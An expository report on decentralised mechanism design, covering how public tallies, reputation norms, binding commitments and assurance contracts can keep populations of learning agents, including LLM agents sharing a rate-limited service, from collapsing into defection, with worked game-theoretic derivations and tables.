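# Decentralised mechanism design: which rules let a population of learning agents avoid collapse when nobody can enforce them

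## What it means to avoid collapse without an enforcer

Decentralised mechanism design is the study of rules that steer a group towards a good outcome when no authority can impose them. It uses tools from mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory. It typically deals with a shared resource, such as a fishery, an irrigation canal or, more recently, a computing service that many AI systems depend on. The participants adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, and they can easily ruin the resource they share.

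*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that has a rate limit. An assistant can send every request that might help its user, or it can hold back. If too many send freely, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to one another, have no way to negotiate a norm, and act too fast for users to approve each request.

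*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. The team started eleven coding agents on a single access key, and three died from dropped connections and a gateway error, although the service had enough capacity to serve all eleven in turn. The team estimated that staggering the agents by five seconds each would have kept them all running. Their remedy was a proxy, a program that intercepts every request and admits, delays or retries it. In tests with simulated agents under contention, the proxy cut the failure rate from 72–100% to 0–18%. But it depends on one party owning all the agents and routing their traffic through it.

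*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share: one organisation may govern them all, several may agree on rules, or the agents may meet in open environments with no central authority. Even when agents have no common owner, a service provider that can tell its customers apart can set a quota for each. A small website facing anonymous crawlers is in a weaker position, and Willis and colleagues point to code-hosting sites that crawlers knocked offline while competing to download training data.

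### Dilemmas, resources and learning agents

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by taking more or giving less, but all are worse off if everyone does so. One example is the public goods game. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, each player has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pot, which then doubles and is split equally among all players. With a hundred players, a contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.02 of it back. Each player ends with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider among 99 contributors ends with 2.98.

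An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. In a single round of this game, the only equilibrium is for everybody to keep the unit. For games with several moves, theorists often use a stricter notion. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if its strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, which rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. Neither notion guarantees a good outcome or explains how a group arrives at one. According to the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, one of the major open challenges of his field is how a mediator who cannot enforce behaviour might lead the agents.

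A *common-pool resource* is a stock, such as fish, that many can draw on and that shrinks with use but regrows if enough is left. A rate-limited service fits this definition only loosely, because its full capacity returns however badly agents overloaded it a minute earlier. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) models this kind of supply. At each step, every agent decides whether to request one unit. All requests succeed if they number no more than the capacity C, but everyone who asked is penalised if they exceed it. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) makes the problem harder by hiding both C and the number of agents from the participants. The agents cannot permanently deplete the supply in either set-up, so "collapse" cannot mean permanent depletion in these models.

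A *learning agent* is one that changes its behaviour in response to its own or others' payoffs, through reinforcement, imitation or reasoning about past play. The learner and the program that makes the moves can be separate. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, each assistant follows a strategy that a language model wrote in advance, and the users learn by copying the model and general instruction used by peers who earn more.

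### Who guards the guardians

Ordinary mechanism design starts from the outcome a designer wants and works backwards to rules that produce it, even though the designer does not know what the participants know or prefer. Formally, a mechanism consists of the moves open to each participant and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of moves. The designer looks for one in which self-interested play leads, in equilibrium, to the desired outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which honoured Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for founding the theory, wrote in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) that it has helped economists to identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures. The theory assumes that somebody has enough control to set the rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of an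 online course, calls mechanism design "top down" for this reason, and warns that whoever has that control may have no motive to use it for cooperation.

In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argues that an equilibrium can do without enforcement only if the participants confine themselves to legal moves, contrary to the common belief that it needs none because nobody gains by leaving it. People also have illegal moves, and Hurwicz calls the game that includes them the true game. An agent with a quota of ten requests a minute may gain nothing by sending fewer, but gain a lot by opening twenty accounts under false names. In that case, the equilibrium of the legal game is not an equilibrium of the true game.

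On his account, enforcement succeeds when its consequences make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. He hesitates to require that this hold no matter what other players do, since a normally law-abiding player may find no advantage in obeying once everyone else cheats. If guards impose the consequences, somebody must watch the guards, and somebody else must watch those watchers.

Hurwicz thought the regress of guards could be stopped. Some devices need no human guard, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of a car leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest. Voters can dismiss the supervisors of corrupt officials while being subject to those officials themselves. He also imagines a closed circle: guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The circle works if watching produces honesty, which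 is a large assumption, because the three guards could also watch one another and split the treasure. Still, it shows that a finite group can in principle supply its own enforcement. Elinor Ostrom, whose field cases of self-governed commons are the best-known evidence for this, likewise preferred mutual enforcement within the group to Hobbes's sovereign.

In this report, "decentralised" means that no central authority has the power to compel the agents. Hurwicz uses *informationally* decentralised to describe a process in which each participant starts with information only about itself. An auction can meet that condition and still depend on a court to make the winner pay.

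### Observation, execution, enforcement

Some rules require only that agents observe what others did and respond with moves already available to them, such as refusing to cooperate with a partner who cheated last time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, calls repeated play with the same partner naturally decentralised because it relies on no commitments. Hurwicz's problem still arises, because somebody has to produce the record of what agents did, and an agent that can falsify it has an illegal move available.

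Other rules need an *executing device*, which carries out only what agents have agreed to. Examples are an escrow account, a smart contract (a program that pays out automatically once its conditions hold) and the mediator in *CoopEval*. Players may delegate their decision to this mediator, which then acts for them according to who else has delegated. A player who declines can act just as before. In the *CoopEval* experiments, language models proposed mediators and contracts and voted on them, and the game software carried out the winning proposal, so the models did not have to build a device that everyone could trust.

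An *enforcer* is an authority that can impose a rule on agents who never agreed to it. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an interested party that lacks an enforcer's powers. The party cannot design a new game, compel behaviour, make agents pay or forbid a strategy. It can only promise to pay agents from its own money, and they must believe the promise. Such promises can still change what agents do, sometimes at little cost, because the promised payment may be for a situation that does not arise once agents respond to the promise.

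A device differs from an enforcer because the people it binds have consented to it; whether it is automated matters little. Hurwicz's tyre spikes work without a guard, but they also puncture the tyres of drivers who never accepted the car park's rules, so they are an enforcer's tool. A human escrow agent can still be an executing device if the parties agreed to the arrangement. Because a device binds only those who sign, a newcomer who signs nothing can keep draining an open-access resource. Whoever maintains the device also becomes a guardian in Juvenal's sense, someone who must be watched in turn. In a simulation, the program that runs the game can serve as device, enforcer or guardian without anyone noting it, so a claim that agents governed themselves depends on what the program did for them.

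### The four levers

A *lever* is a rule or device that changes what agents see, promise or pay without changing their goals. This differs from training or instructing an AI system to be kinder, which works only as far as developers and users choose to do it.

- A *public tally* is a total that all can see, such as how much the group took or how many cooperated, without names attached.
- *Reputation* is a record of what a named agent did before, visible to its later partners.
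- A *binding commitment* is a promise that the agent can no longer break once it has made it, and it is conditional if it depends on what others do or promise.
- A *side payment* is a transfer between agents that depends on the actions taken and creates no new wealth.

Tallies and reputation depend on observing what agents do. Commitments and side payments usually also need a device that executes them, because otherwise an agent can quietly take back its promise or its money.

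### Two forms of collapse

A resource collapses when it falls too low to recover. A population collapses when its agents settle on defection (taking more or giving less) and none of them gains by being the first to stop. In a public goods game or a rate-limited service, only the population can collapse. Nothing is physically damaged, so the group in a public goods game could move from 1 unit each to 2 immediately if everyone switched together. In a fishery, both kinds of collapse are possible, and the fish stock can die out even while most of the fishers are holding back.

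An *attractor* is a state that a population moves towards and then stays near. The *collapsing region* is the set of starting states that lead to ruin of the resource or near-universal defection, and the *tipping share* is the share of cooperating agents at the edge of that region. A lever can help by moving the population out of the region or by shrinking the region, but it seldom removes the bad attractor. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism they study can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided there is enough future play for the mechanisms that rely on it. They note that universal, unconditional defection also remains an equilibrium.

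Thresholds of this kind appear in experiments. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four language-model agents a simulated energy reserve and varied how fast it regrew. The agents preserved the reserve as long as their demand stayed within the maximum that regrowth could replace, and overdrew it when demand exceeded that maximum.

Avoiding collapse is a modest standard, because a group can meet it and still leave resources unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had language-model agents choose between two simulated servers. Groups built on each of the five models tested left capacity idle even after the agents shared evidence of what was available.

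### A stock that survives only above two thirds

The common-pool game of Willis and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. In it, n players share a stock S, which can never exceed a capacity k. In each round a cooperator takes S/2n and a defector takes S/n. The remaining stock, S', then grows by 2S'(1 − S'/k). The derivation below is this report's own, based on their equations.

Suppose that a constant share c of the players cooperates. Together the players take S(1 − c/2), which leaves

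S' = cS/2.

After growth the next round begins with

S' + 2S'(1 − S'/k) = (cS/2)(3 − cS/k).

The stock is steady when this equals S. Dividing both sides by S gives 1 = (c/2)(3 − cS/k), and solving for S gives

S = k(3c − 2)/c².

The result is positive only if c exceeds two thirds. When S is tiny, crowding no longer slows growth, and each round multiplies the stock by about 3c/2, which is above 1 exactly when c is above two thirds. For any such c, the stock settles at the steady level from any positive starting level, so in this game collapse depends on the cooperating share, not on how small the stock is at the start.

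| Cooperating share c | Long-run stock | Total taken per round | Each cooperator takes | Each defector takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | 0.5k | 0.5k/n | – |
| 0.8 | 0.625k | 0.375k | 0.3125k/n | 0.625k/n |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 60% of players cooperate (c = 0.6), the stock still collapses, but slowly. A pool that starts full is at 72% of capacity at the start of the second round, about 16% at the start of the tenth and 5% at the start of the twentieth. If everyone defects, the pool empties in one round and never recovers. In a group of 64, 43 cooperators are just enough to prevent collapse, but they sustain a stock of only about 3% of capacity.

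At c = 0.8, the group takes a quarter less in total than it does under full cooperation, but each defector takes more than any player would if everyone cooperated. The strength of the temptation to defect depends on the size of the group. If one player in a group of four defects permanently while the others keep cooperating, the stock falls to 0.44k and the defector ends up with 0.44k/n a round, less than the 0.5k/n it got by cooperating. Over the twenty rounds that Willis and colleagues simulate, the defector still comes out ahead because the stock takes time to fall. In a group of a hundred, the same switch lowers the stock by about 1% and nearly doubles the defector's take permanently.

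Learning agents will not hold c constant. In any round, a defector takes exactly twice what a cooperator takes, whatever the state of the stock, so an agent that copies the members of its group with higher payoffs copies defectors. When Willis and colleagues simulated imitation among users, the larger groups did end up mostly selfish and poor. Those groups already had a public tally, since the simulator truthfully told every player how many had cooperated in the previous round. A player told that 45 of 64 cooperated can work out that three more lasting defections would exhaust the stock. But it cannot see who the nineteen defectors are, and if it cooperates, it still takes only half of what it could.

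## Theory: public tallies and reputation

A player who sees only a public tally cannot single out a defector, but it can respond to a bad count by giving up its own restraint. If all players expect this response from one another, each has a reason to hold back, even without an enforcer. Game theorists have worked out how much restraint such threats can sustain when agents see only a total, and how much more they can sustain when agents see named records. Most of these results concern equilibria, so they show only that restraint can last once everybody expects it.

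### A true count and a permanent stop

In one public goods game, ten players each have one unit per round to keep or contribute. Contributions triple, and all ten share the pot equally. A player who contributes a unit gets 0.3 back from it, so keeping the unit gains 0.7. Each player ends a round with 3 if everybody contributes and with 1 if nobody does. After every round the players see a true count of the contributions, and another round follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose they all follow the same rule: contribute until a count falls below ten, then stop for good.

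A player who holds back ends that round with 3.7 and every later round with 1. A player who keeps contributing gets 3 each time. Cooperation therefore holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.7 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. This is an undemanding condition, since a game with that continuation probability lasts only 1.35 rounds on average. The threat is also credible. Once the others have stopped, a lone contributor loses 0.7 a round, so stopping is in each player's own interest and the equilibrium is subgame perfect. The players need nothing from outside except an honest count.

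Group size hardly matters so far. With n players and a pot that multiplies by r, the threshold is (1 − r/n)/(r − r/n), which rises towards 1/r as the group grows. It never exceeds one third in the tripled game, and it is just under one half in the hundred-player game of Willis and colleagues, where the pot doubles. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that a single bit of information per round is enough for a group of any size if it reliably reveals whether anybody defected.

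The threat fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody contributes in that round, so the threat has no force in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

### When contributions fail by accident

If each contribution fails by accident 5% of the time, as when a connection drops, and the unit stays with its owner, all ten contributions arrive in only 0.95¹⁰ of rounds, or about 60%. The strict rule then ends cooperation after two and a half rounds on average, although nobody has cheated. If δ is 0.99, the game lasts a hundred rounds on average, and players who all kept trying to contribute would each gain 190 units more than players in a group that never contributes. Under the strict rule, they each gain fewer than five.

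The group can overlook a few missing contributions, or it can suspend cooperation for a limited time instead of for good. Both changes weaken the deterrent, so the group has to choose them together. Let p be the chance of a suspension when all ten try to contribute, p* the chance when one of them deliberately holds back, and T the length of the suspension in rounds. Holding back saves 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 units on average. It costs δ(p* − p)(1 − δᵀ)W in expected later gains, where

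W = 1.9/(1 − δ + δp(1 − δᵀ))

is what a player expects to gain, from a cooperative round onwards, over a group that never contributes. For δ = 0.99, the shortest suspensions that still deter are these:

| Missing contributions overlooked | Chance of suspension if all try | Chance if one holds back | Shortest suspension that deters | Share of the 190 units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 1 round | 72% |
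| 1 | 8.6% | 37% | 2 rounds | 85% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7.1% | 7 rounds | 93% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.84% | 71 rounds | 95% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.06% | none is long enough | – |

As the group tolerates more missing contributions, suspensions become rarer and have to be longer. If it overlooks four, one player's deliberate withholding so rarely brings the total to five that even a permanent suspension would not deter anyone. Overlooking three is best in theory, but the threat of a 71-round suspension is hard to believe because all ten players would want to end it after the first few rounds. Overlooking two is nearly as good, and players would need far less resolve to carry out the suspension.

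Economists met this problem in the study of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that police their own agreement while demand fluctuates. A firm that sees a low price cannot tell whether demand has fallen or a rival has secretly sold more. The firms respond with a price war of limited length and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and all of them know this, but they still fight price wars because cheating would be profitable if low prices did not trigger them.

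Such suspensions waste what the innocent would have earned. A group can avoid much of this waste if its information points to a culprit, since it can then shift rewards from the likely culprit to the others. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that this requires patterns of play at which no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by another. If such patterns exist, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure alone. A plain count fails this test when everyone is trying to contribute, which is the outcome the group wants, because a missing unit from one player looks the same as a missing unit from any other.

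### One agent in a noisy crowd

Errors make these rules less effective in larger groups. With a hundred agents and the same tripled pot, 5% error rate and continuation probability of 0.99, the best rule of the kind in the table overlooks ten missing contributions, suspends cooperation for 73 rounds after an eleventh, and preserves 63% of the possible gain, compared with 95% for ten agents. With a thousand agents, no threshold deters anyone from withholding a contribution, even if the penalty is a permanent end to cooperation. About fifty contributions fail by accident in a typical round, commonly varying by about seven either way, so one more missing contribution almost never affects whether the penalty is triggered.

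A cleverer rule might extract more from the same count. Sugaya and Wolitzky establish a limit for all such rules when each agent's errors are independent of the others'. Their measure of information is *channel capacity*, C: the most that the public signal can reveal in one round about what the agents actually did. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of values that the signal can take. They prove that in any equilibrium, the gain that agents forgo by not deviating is, on average, at most

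K√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N),

where N is the number of agents and K depends only on the error rate and the range of payoffs. When this bound is close to zero, agents do roughly what pays them at once, whatever rule they claim to follow. An exact count of N contributions can take N + 1 values, so its capacity per agent is at most log(N + 1)/N. That comes to 0.24 for ten agents and 0.007 for a thousand. To make up for this, the expected length of the game has to grow almost in proportion to the group.

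A separate argument for the same conclusion comes from *differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics so that no individual's data noticeably changes the result. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that the signals in large noisy games can meet this standard without anyone intending it, and that repeated play then moves closer to what agents would do in a single round. A designer who blurs a tally to protect agents' privacy should therefore expect it to lose some of its deterrent effect, because the blur makes it harder to detect the individual deviations that the threat is meant to punish.

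If the public signal has a separate entry for each agent, its capacity per agent stays constant as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is possible even when these entries are incomplete. In their random auditing model, each agent's action becomes public with some fixed probability, and cooperation is possible if the agents' patience grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the group's size.

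The agents must also use the names to sanction individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky examine equilibria in which everybody's prospects rise and fall together, as in a price war. They find that the patience these equilibria require grows exponentially with the size of the group, even when everyone sees exactly what everyone else did. They cite David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the whole project ends if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot. Their analysis supports Hume when the threat is that cooperation ends for everyone. Large groups that do cooperate, such as the communities Ostrom documented, typically sanction the individual who broke the rule.

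Even targeted rewards can fail if some agents never cooperate. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies large populations in which a few agents always take the same action and everyone can tell agents apart. If an agent that never contributes can secure more than the population average, ordinary agents can do as well by copying it. Voluntary provision of a public good is then impossible, even if the group can pay contributors individually. It becomes possible if the group can penalise non-contributors, but a group that penalises agents who never accepted its rules is acting as an enforcer.

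### Helping those who helped others

In many populations, an agent meets strangers rather than repeat partners, and it can know a stranger only through the stranger's dealings with others. Biologists call cooperation on this basis *indirect reciprocity*. They usually model it with a donation game, in which each encounter lets a donor give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself.

In the *image scoring* model of Nowak and Sigmund (1998), a donor's reputation depends only on whether it helped or refused; according to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, this was the simplest strategy proposed for discriminating between partners. Let q be the chance that a donor knows its recipient's record. Discriminating donors help unless they know that the recipient has refused to help before. In a population of discriminators with clean records, each agent receives b and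 pays c for every pair of turns as recipient and donor, a net b − c. A lone defector pays nothing and receives b only from donors who do not know its record, which gives it b(1 − q). Discriminators do better if b − c > b(1 − q), that is, if

q > c/b.

If help gives the recipient five times what the donor gives up, the recipient's record has to reach more than a fifth of the donors. This threshold does not depend on group size. Each donor responds to one recipient's record, so accidents elsewhere in the population do not obscure what that recipient did.

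### Punishers who look like cheats

A defect of image scoring is that a discriminator that refuses to help a cheat looks like a cheat itself, because observers record only the refusal. Suppose that a record consists of the agent's last action. Refusing saves c, but with probability q a later donor knows of the refusal and withholds b. Refusing a cheat therefore loses qb − c, which is positive exactly when q exceeds c/b. A good record is worth having under the same condition, so whenever agents have a reason to keep one, they lose by punishing cheats.

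A self-interested agent would rather help everybody, including cheats, to keep a spotless record, and leave others to refuse the cheats. This is *second-order free riding*, in which an agent cooperates but does not do its share of the punishing that protects cooperation. A population of such agents has no defence against the next defector. The ten players with their count avoid this problem, since each gains by stopping once the others have stopped. Under image scoring, errors make the problem worse. An agent that fails to help by accident earns a bad record, and so does any agent that then refuses to help it. In later models, cooperation is not stable under these conditions.

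A *second-order norm* fixes this by judging the donor's action in light of the recipient's reputation. Under the norm known as standing, donors lose reputation only when they refuse to help a recipient in good repute. A donor who refuses to help a cheat therefore saves the effort of helping and loses no reputation, so punishing cheats is in the donor's own interest.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) systematically searched norms that label each agent good or bad, including third-order norms, which also take into account the donor's earlier reputation. They found eight, now called the *leading eight*, that maintain full cooperation and keep defectors out once the whole population has adopted one of them. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explains that an agent who refuses to help a good recipient gets a bad reputation under all eight, but the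 reputation of an agent who helps a bad recipient depends on the norm. Simple standing lets such an agent keep its good reputation, while stern judging labels it bad, which also penalises second-order free riding.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, characterised all the stable norms under public assessment, allowing for errors in both action and judgement. The restriction to public assessment matters because, according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework has a central authority that observes everyone and assigns the reputations. That authority compels nobody, so it is not an enforcer, but the agents depend on it for every judgement they make.

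### Opinions that drift apart

Without a central record, agents form their own opinions of each other, and these can differ. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated how the leading eight fare under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Each agent kept a private list of whom it considered good or bad. Each bystander had a 90% chance of observing an encounter and misread what the donor did 5% of the time.

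Suppose a donor wrongly believes that a blameless recipient is bad and refuses to help. The donor considers this a justified punishment, but observers who think well of the recipient see an unprovoked refusal and lower their opinion of the donor. When these observers later refuse to help the donor, others who missed the first refusal think less of them in turn. The information that fixed image scoring thus lets one disagreement cause others. Stern judging, which had done particularly well in models with public reputations, ended in essentially random opinions. Under another of the eight norms, everyone eventually considered everyone else bad.

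Hilbe and colleagues then let fifty agents imitate more successful peers, with a benefit five times the cost and a choice of three strategies: one of the leading eight, helping always, and never helping. For four of the eight norms, agents used the norm less than 1% of the time and nearly always defected. They used a fifth norm half the time, but it produced no cooperation because its followers judged everybody to be bad. They used two more between a quarter and a third of the time, in a cycle set off by second-order free riders. Unconditional helpers spread among the norm's followers, defectors spread among the helpers, and the norm then slowly returned. Only *consistent standing* dominated, with agents using it 89% of the time. Under this norm, exactly one action keeps a donor's reputation good in each situation. When both agents have bad reputations, that action is to help, whereas under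 stern judging it is to refuse. Even so, average cooperation rarely rose above 65% across the costs, error rates and observation rates that Hilbe and colleagues tried.

The norms and the error process in these simulations are simple, and *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* suggests that finer scores than "good" and "bad" may help. However, in the model of *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, where reputations come in degrees, help has to be worth more relative to what the helper gives up for cooperation to be stable if reputations respond only weakly to what observers see.

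### Cheap new names

A shared, accurate record is useless against an agent that can escape it by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse a large population in which a fraction α of the players leaves after each round and newcomers replace them. The system pairs players at random. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Beyond pairing players, the system only publishes the history of each name, so the players must do any punishing themselves.

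When players have fixed names, they can sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a player can defect and return under a new name, and everybody will trust it as a newcomer. The players could instead stop cooperating permanently after any defection by anyone. This is in effect a tally rule because it doesn't require names, so changing names doesn't weaken it. But cooperation under this rule cannot survive mistakes, as the ten-player game showed.

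What does survive is a convention that newcomers pay dues. When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. In a large population with rare mistakes, the veteran has to do so with probability 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)) to make a fresh start unprofitable. The cost follows directly. A fraction α of players are newcomers, each meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, and each such defection reduces the pair's total payoff from 2 to 1. The average loss per player and round is therefore

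α(1 − α) × 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)) = α/(2 − α).

If 10% of players leave each round, veterans exploit newcomers in about 58% of the meetings between them, and the population loses about 5% of what full cooperation would yield. If 25% leave, the loss is about 14%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population with occasional mistakes, as long as fewer than 30% of players leave each round.

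Their model allows a direct comparison of tallies and named records. In the table, the average payoff per round is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

| Rule | What players must be able to see | Payoff without mistakes | Payoff in a large population with rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good after any defection | Whether anyone defected | 1 | 0 |
| Defect against last round's rule-breakers, fixed names | Each name's record, and that names are permanent | 1 | Close to 1 |
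| The same rule, free names | Each name's record | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Newcomers pay dues, free names | Each name's record, and who is new | About 1 − α/(2 − α) | About 1 − α/(2 − α) |

A tally needs very little bookkeeping, but it works only in a group that is small or almost free of error. A named record limits the damage from a mistake to the agent that made it, but somebody has to keep the names stable and the entries accurate.

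Entry fees could replace dues, and Friedman and Resnick note that a fee wastes nothing in itself because it is only a transfer. But a fee high enough to deter rich players from discarding names may exclude poor ones altogether. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person at most one special identifier for each social arena. The intermediary uses a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that lets it certify an identifier without learning which one it has certified. Nobody is forced to use these identifiers, but players choose to because others defect against anyone with an ordinary name. The scheme assumes that the intermediary can recognise a person who applies twice. Because software agents are easy to copy, an agent's identifier would have to belong to its owner.

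Even when agents keep stable names, they may be able to tamper with their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies players who meet at random and can add signals to their own records or remove them. A player who can delete entries can always shorten a long record, so a longer record is never worth less than a shorter one, and bad marks no longer work as punishment. Pei proves that players with sufficiently long expected lives then almost never cooperate, which reverses the usual finding that a longer future helps cooperation. A reputation system for long-lived agents therefore has to stop them from altering their own records.

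## Theory: binding commitments

Threats to stop cooperating work only if agents expect to interact again. A binding commitment can work in a single round, because an agent gives up the option to defect before anybody acts.

Giving up an option can benefit an agent because it changes what others do. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) gives the example of two people choosing between a boxing match and a concert. They get nothing if they go to different events. If both go to the match, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 1, and if both go to the concert, the payoffs are reversed. Whoever can commit first picks their favourite event, and the other person does best to follow.

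The same move fails in a social dilemma. In the ten-player game with tripled contributions, a player who commits to contributing gives the others no reason to follow, because each still gains 0.7 by keeping its unit. If nobody follows, the committed player ends with 0.3 and the others with 1.3 each. The promise has to be conditional to change what the others do.

### Contracts that lapse below a threshold

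The simplest conditional promise is an *assurance contract*. Each participant pledges to contribute, often by paying into an escrow account. If enough of them pledge by a deadline, the pledges take effect. Otherwise the contract lapses and participants get back any money they paid, so nobody risks contributing alone.

Suppose the ten players can sign a contract with a threshold of four. If exactly four sign, each signer receives 1.2 and each of the six outsiders receives 2.2, for a total of 18 out of a possible 30. Nobody gains by switching, since a signer who leaves voids the contract and gets 1, while an outsider who joins gets 1.5 instead of 2.2. A threshold of three would be useless, because three contributors would get only 0.9 each, less than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed.

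This is the *participation problem*. An agreement to provide something that everyone shares also benefits those who stay out, and they do better than the members. Raising the threshold helps because it makes more signatures indispensable:

| Signers required | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 26 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – | 30 |

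A contract that needs all ten signatures yields the full total of 30, but a single missing signature voids it and leaves each player with 1. If each signature independently fails to arrive 5% of the time by accident, the contract takes effect in only 60% of cases, and the expected total is about 22. A threshold of nine raises the expected total to about 27.6. That threshold would invite free-riding if signatures never failed, but with these failures, a player who withholds its signature has a 30% chance of bringing the contract down, and the expected loss from this slightly outweighs the expected gain from free-riding. At a threshold of eight, the expected gain is larger, so players again have a reason to free-ride.

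Deliberate refusals are harder to deal with, because the other players may sign a new contract without the refuser. If one player's refusal voids the ten-signer contract, the other nine would get 2.7 each from a new contract among themselves and only 1 each without it. A player who expects them to sign the new contract will refuse the first one and collect 3.7.

Suppose each refusal removes a player for good, and the remaining players then consider a contract that requires all of them to sign. Four remaining players will sign, since no smaller contract would help them. With five, six or seven left, one player refuses because it expects the process to end with four signers, which would give it 2.2 instead of the 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1 it would get by signing. Eight players sign because each gets 2.4 by signing, more than the 2.2 it would get by refusing. With nine or ten left, a player again does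 better by refusing, so the process ends with eight signers and a total payoff of 26. To reach 30, the group would also have to bind itself never to offer a smaller contract.

It is also an equilibrium for nobody to sign, because a single signature changes nothing. An entrepreneur can remove this equilibrium by promising signers a small bonus if the contract fails. The bonus does not attract free-riders, who expect the contract to succeed without them.

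### Conditional contributions that evolve

In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) lets players find the terms of their commitments over repeated rounds, whereas a threshold contract fixes its terms in advance. Each player knows only its own preferences. The leading application is climate treaties, which no central authority can enforce.

A game belongs to his class of "dilemma games" if no player ever loses when others contribute more, and if it has an equilibrium, called the default, that is worse for everybody than some other outcome. He makes an exception for players who care only about their own action. The class covers public goods games, common-pool resources if restraint counts as a contribution, and games in which players contribute in several ways at once, such as cutting emissions and paying for research. It is wider than the class of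 social dilemmas because it includes some games in which players would cooperate if they could be sure that their partners would too.

Each period of the mechanism runs as follows:

1. Every player submits two statements of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much in total".
2. The mechanism finds all the outcomes that satisfy at least one statement from every player and selects one at random. If there are none, everybody plays the default.
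3. It rewrites both of each player's statements to match the selected outcome, and reports only the outcome and the rewritten statements.

Suppose all ten players start by contributing nothing, and each submits two statements, "0 if the others give at least 0" and "1 if the others give at least 9". The mechanism can select either no contributions or ten. If it selects ten, it changes every statement to "1 if the others give at least 9". If a player then withdraws, no outcome satisfies everyone, so each player's payoff falls from 3 to 1. Players need two statements so that they can protect what they already have with one and propose something better with the other.

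Oechssler assumes that players treat the rewritten statements as a forecast of what the others will submit next. They choose a *better response*, meaning any message that leaves them no worse off than now if the forecast is right. They also avoid *exploitable* messages, which could lead to a worse outcome if others changed theirs. For example, when all ten contribute and earn 3, no player will offer to contribute alongside only three others, since that could leave the player with 1.2.

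He proves that this process can settle only in outcomes that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no player can gain unless another loses. Once everybody does better than under the default, no permitted message can make anyone worse off. As long as some change would help some players and harm none, there is also some chance that all players propose it in the same period.

An outcome can be Pareto optimal without full cooperation. Suppose that seven players offer to contribute if at least six others do, while three offer nothing if at least seven others contribute. The seven get 2.1 each and the three get 3.1 each, for a total of 24. The three will not change their offers, since full cooperation would give them only 3 each. The process can reach this outcome from zero, and it then stays there. With only six contributors, it would eventually leave the outcome, because the outsiders would get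 2.8 each and could gain from full cooperation. The mechanism therefore reduces the participation problem but does not eliminate it. The problem may be worse if some players are more patient than Oechssler assumes, since a player who always refuses to contribute can wait for the other nine to settle without it.

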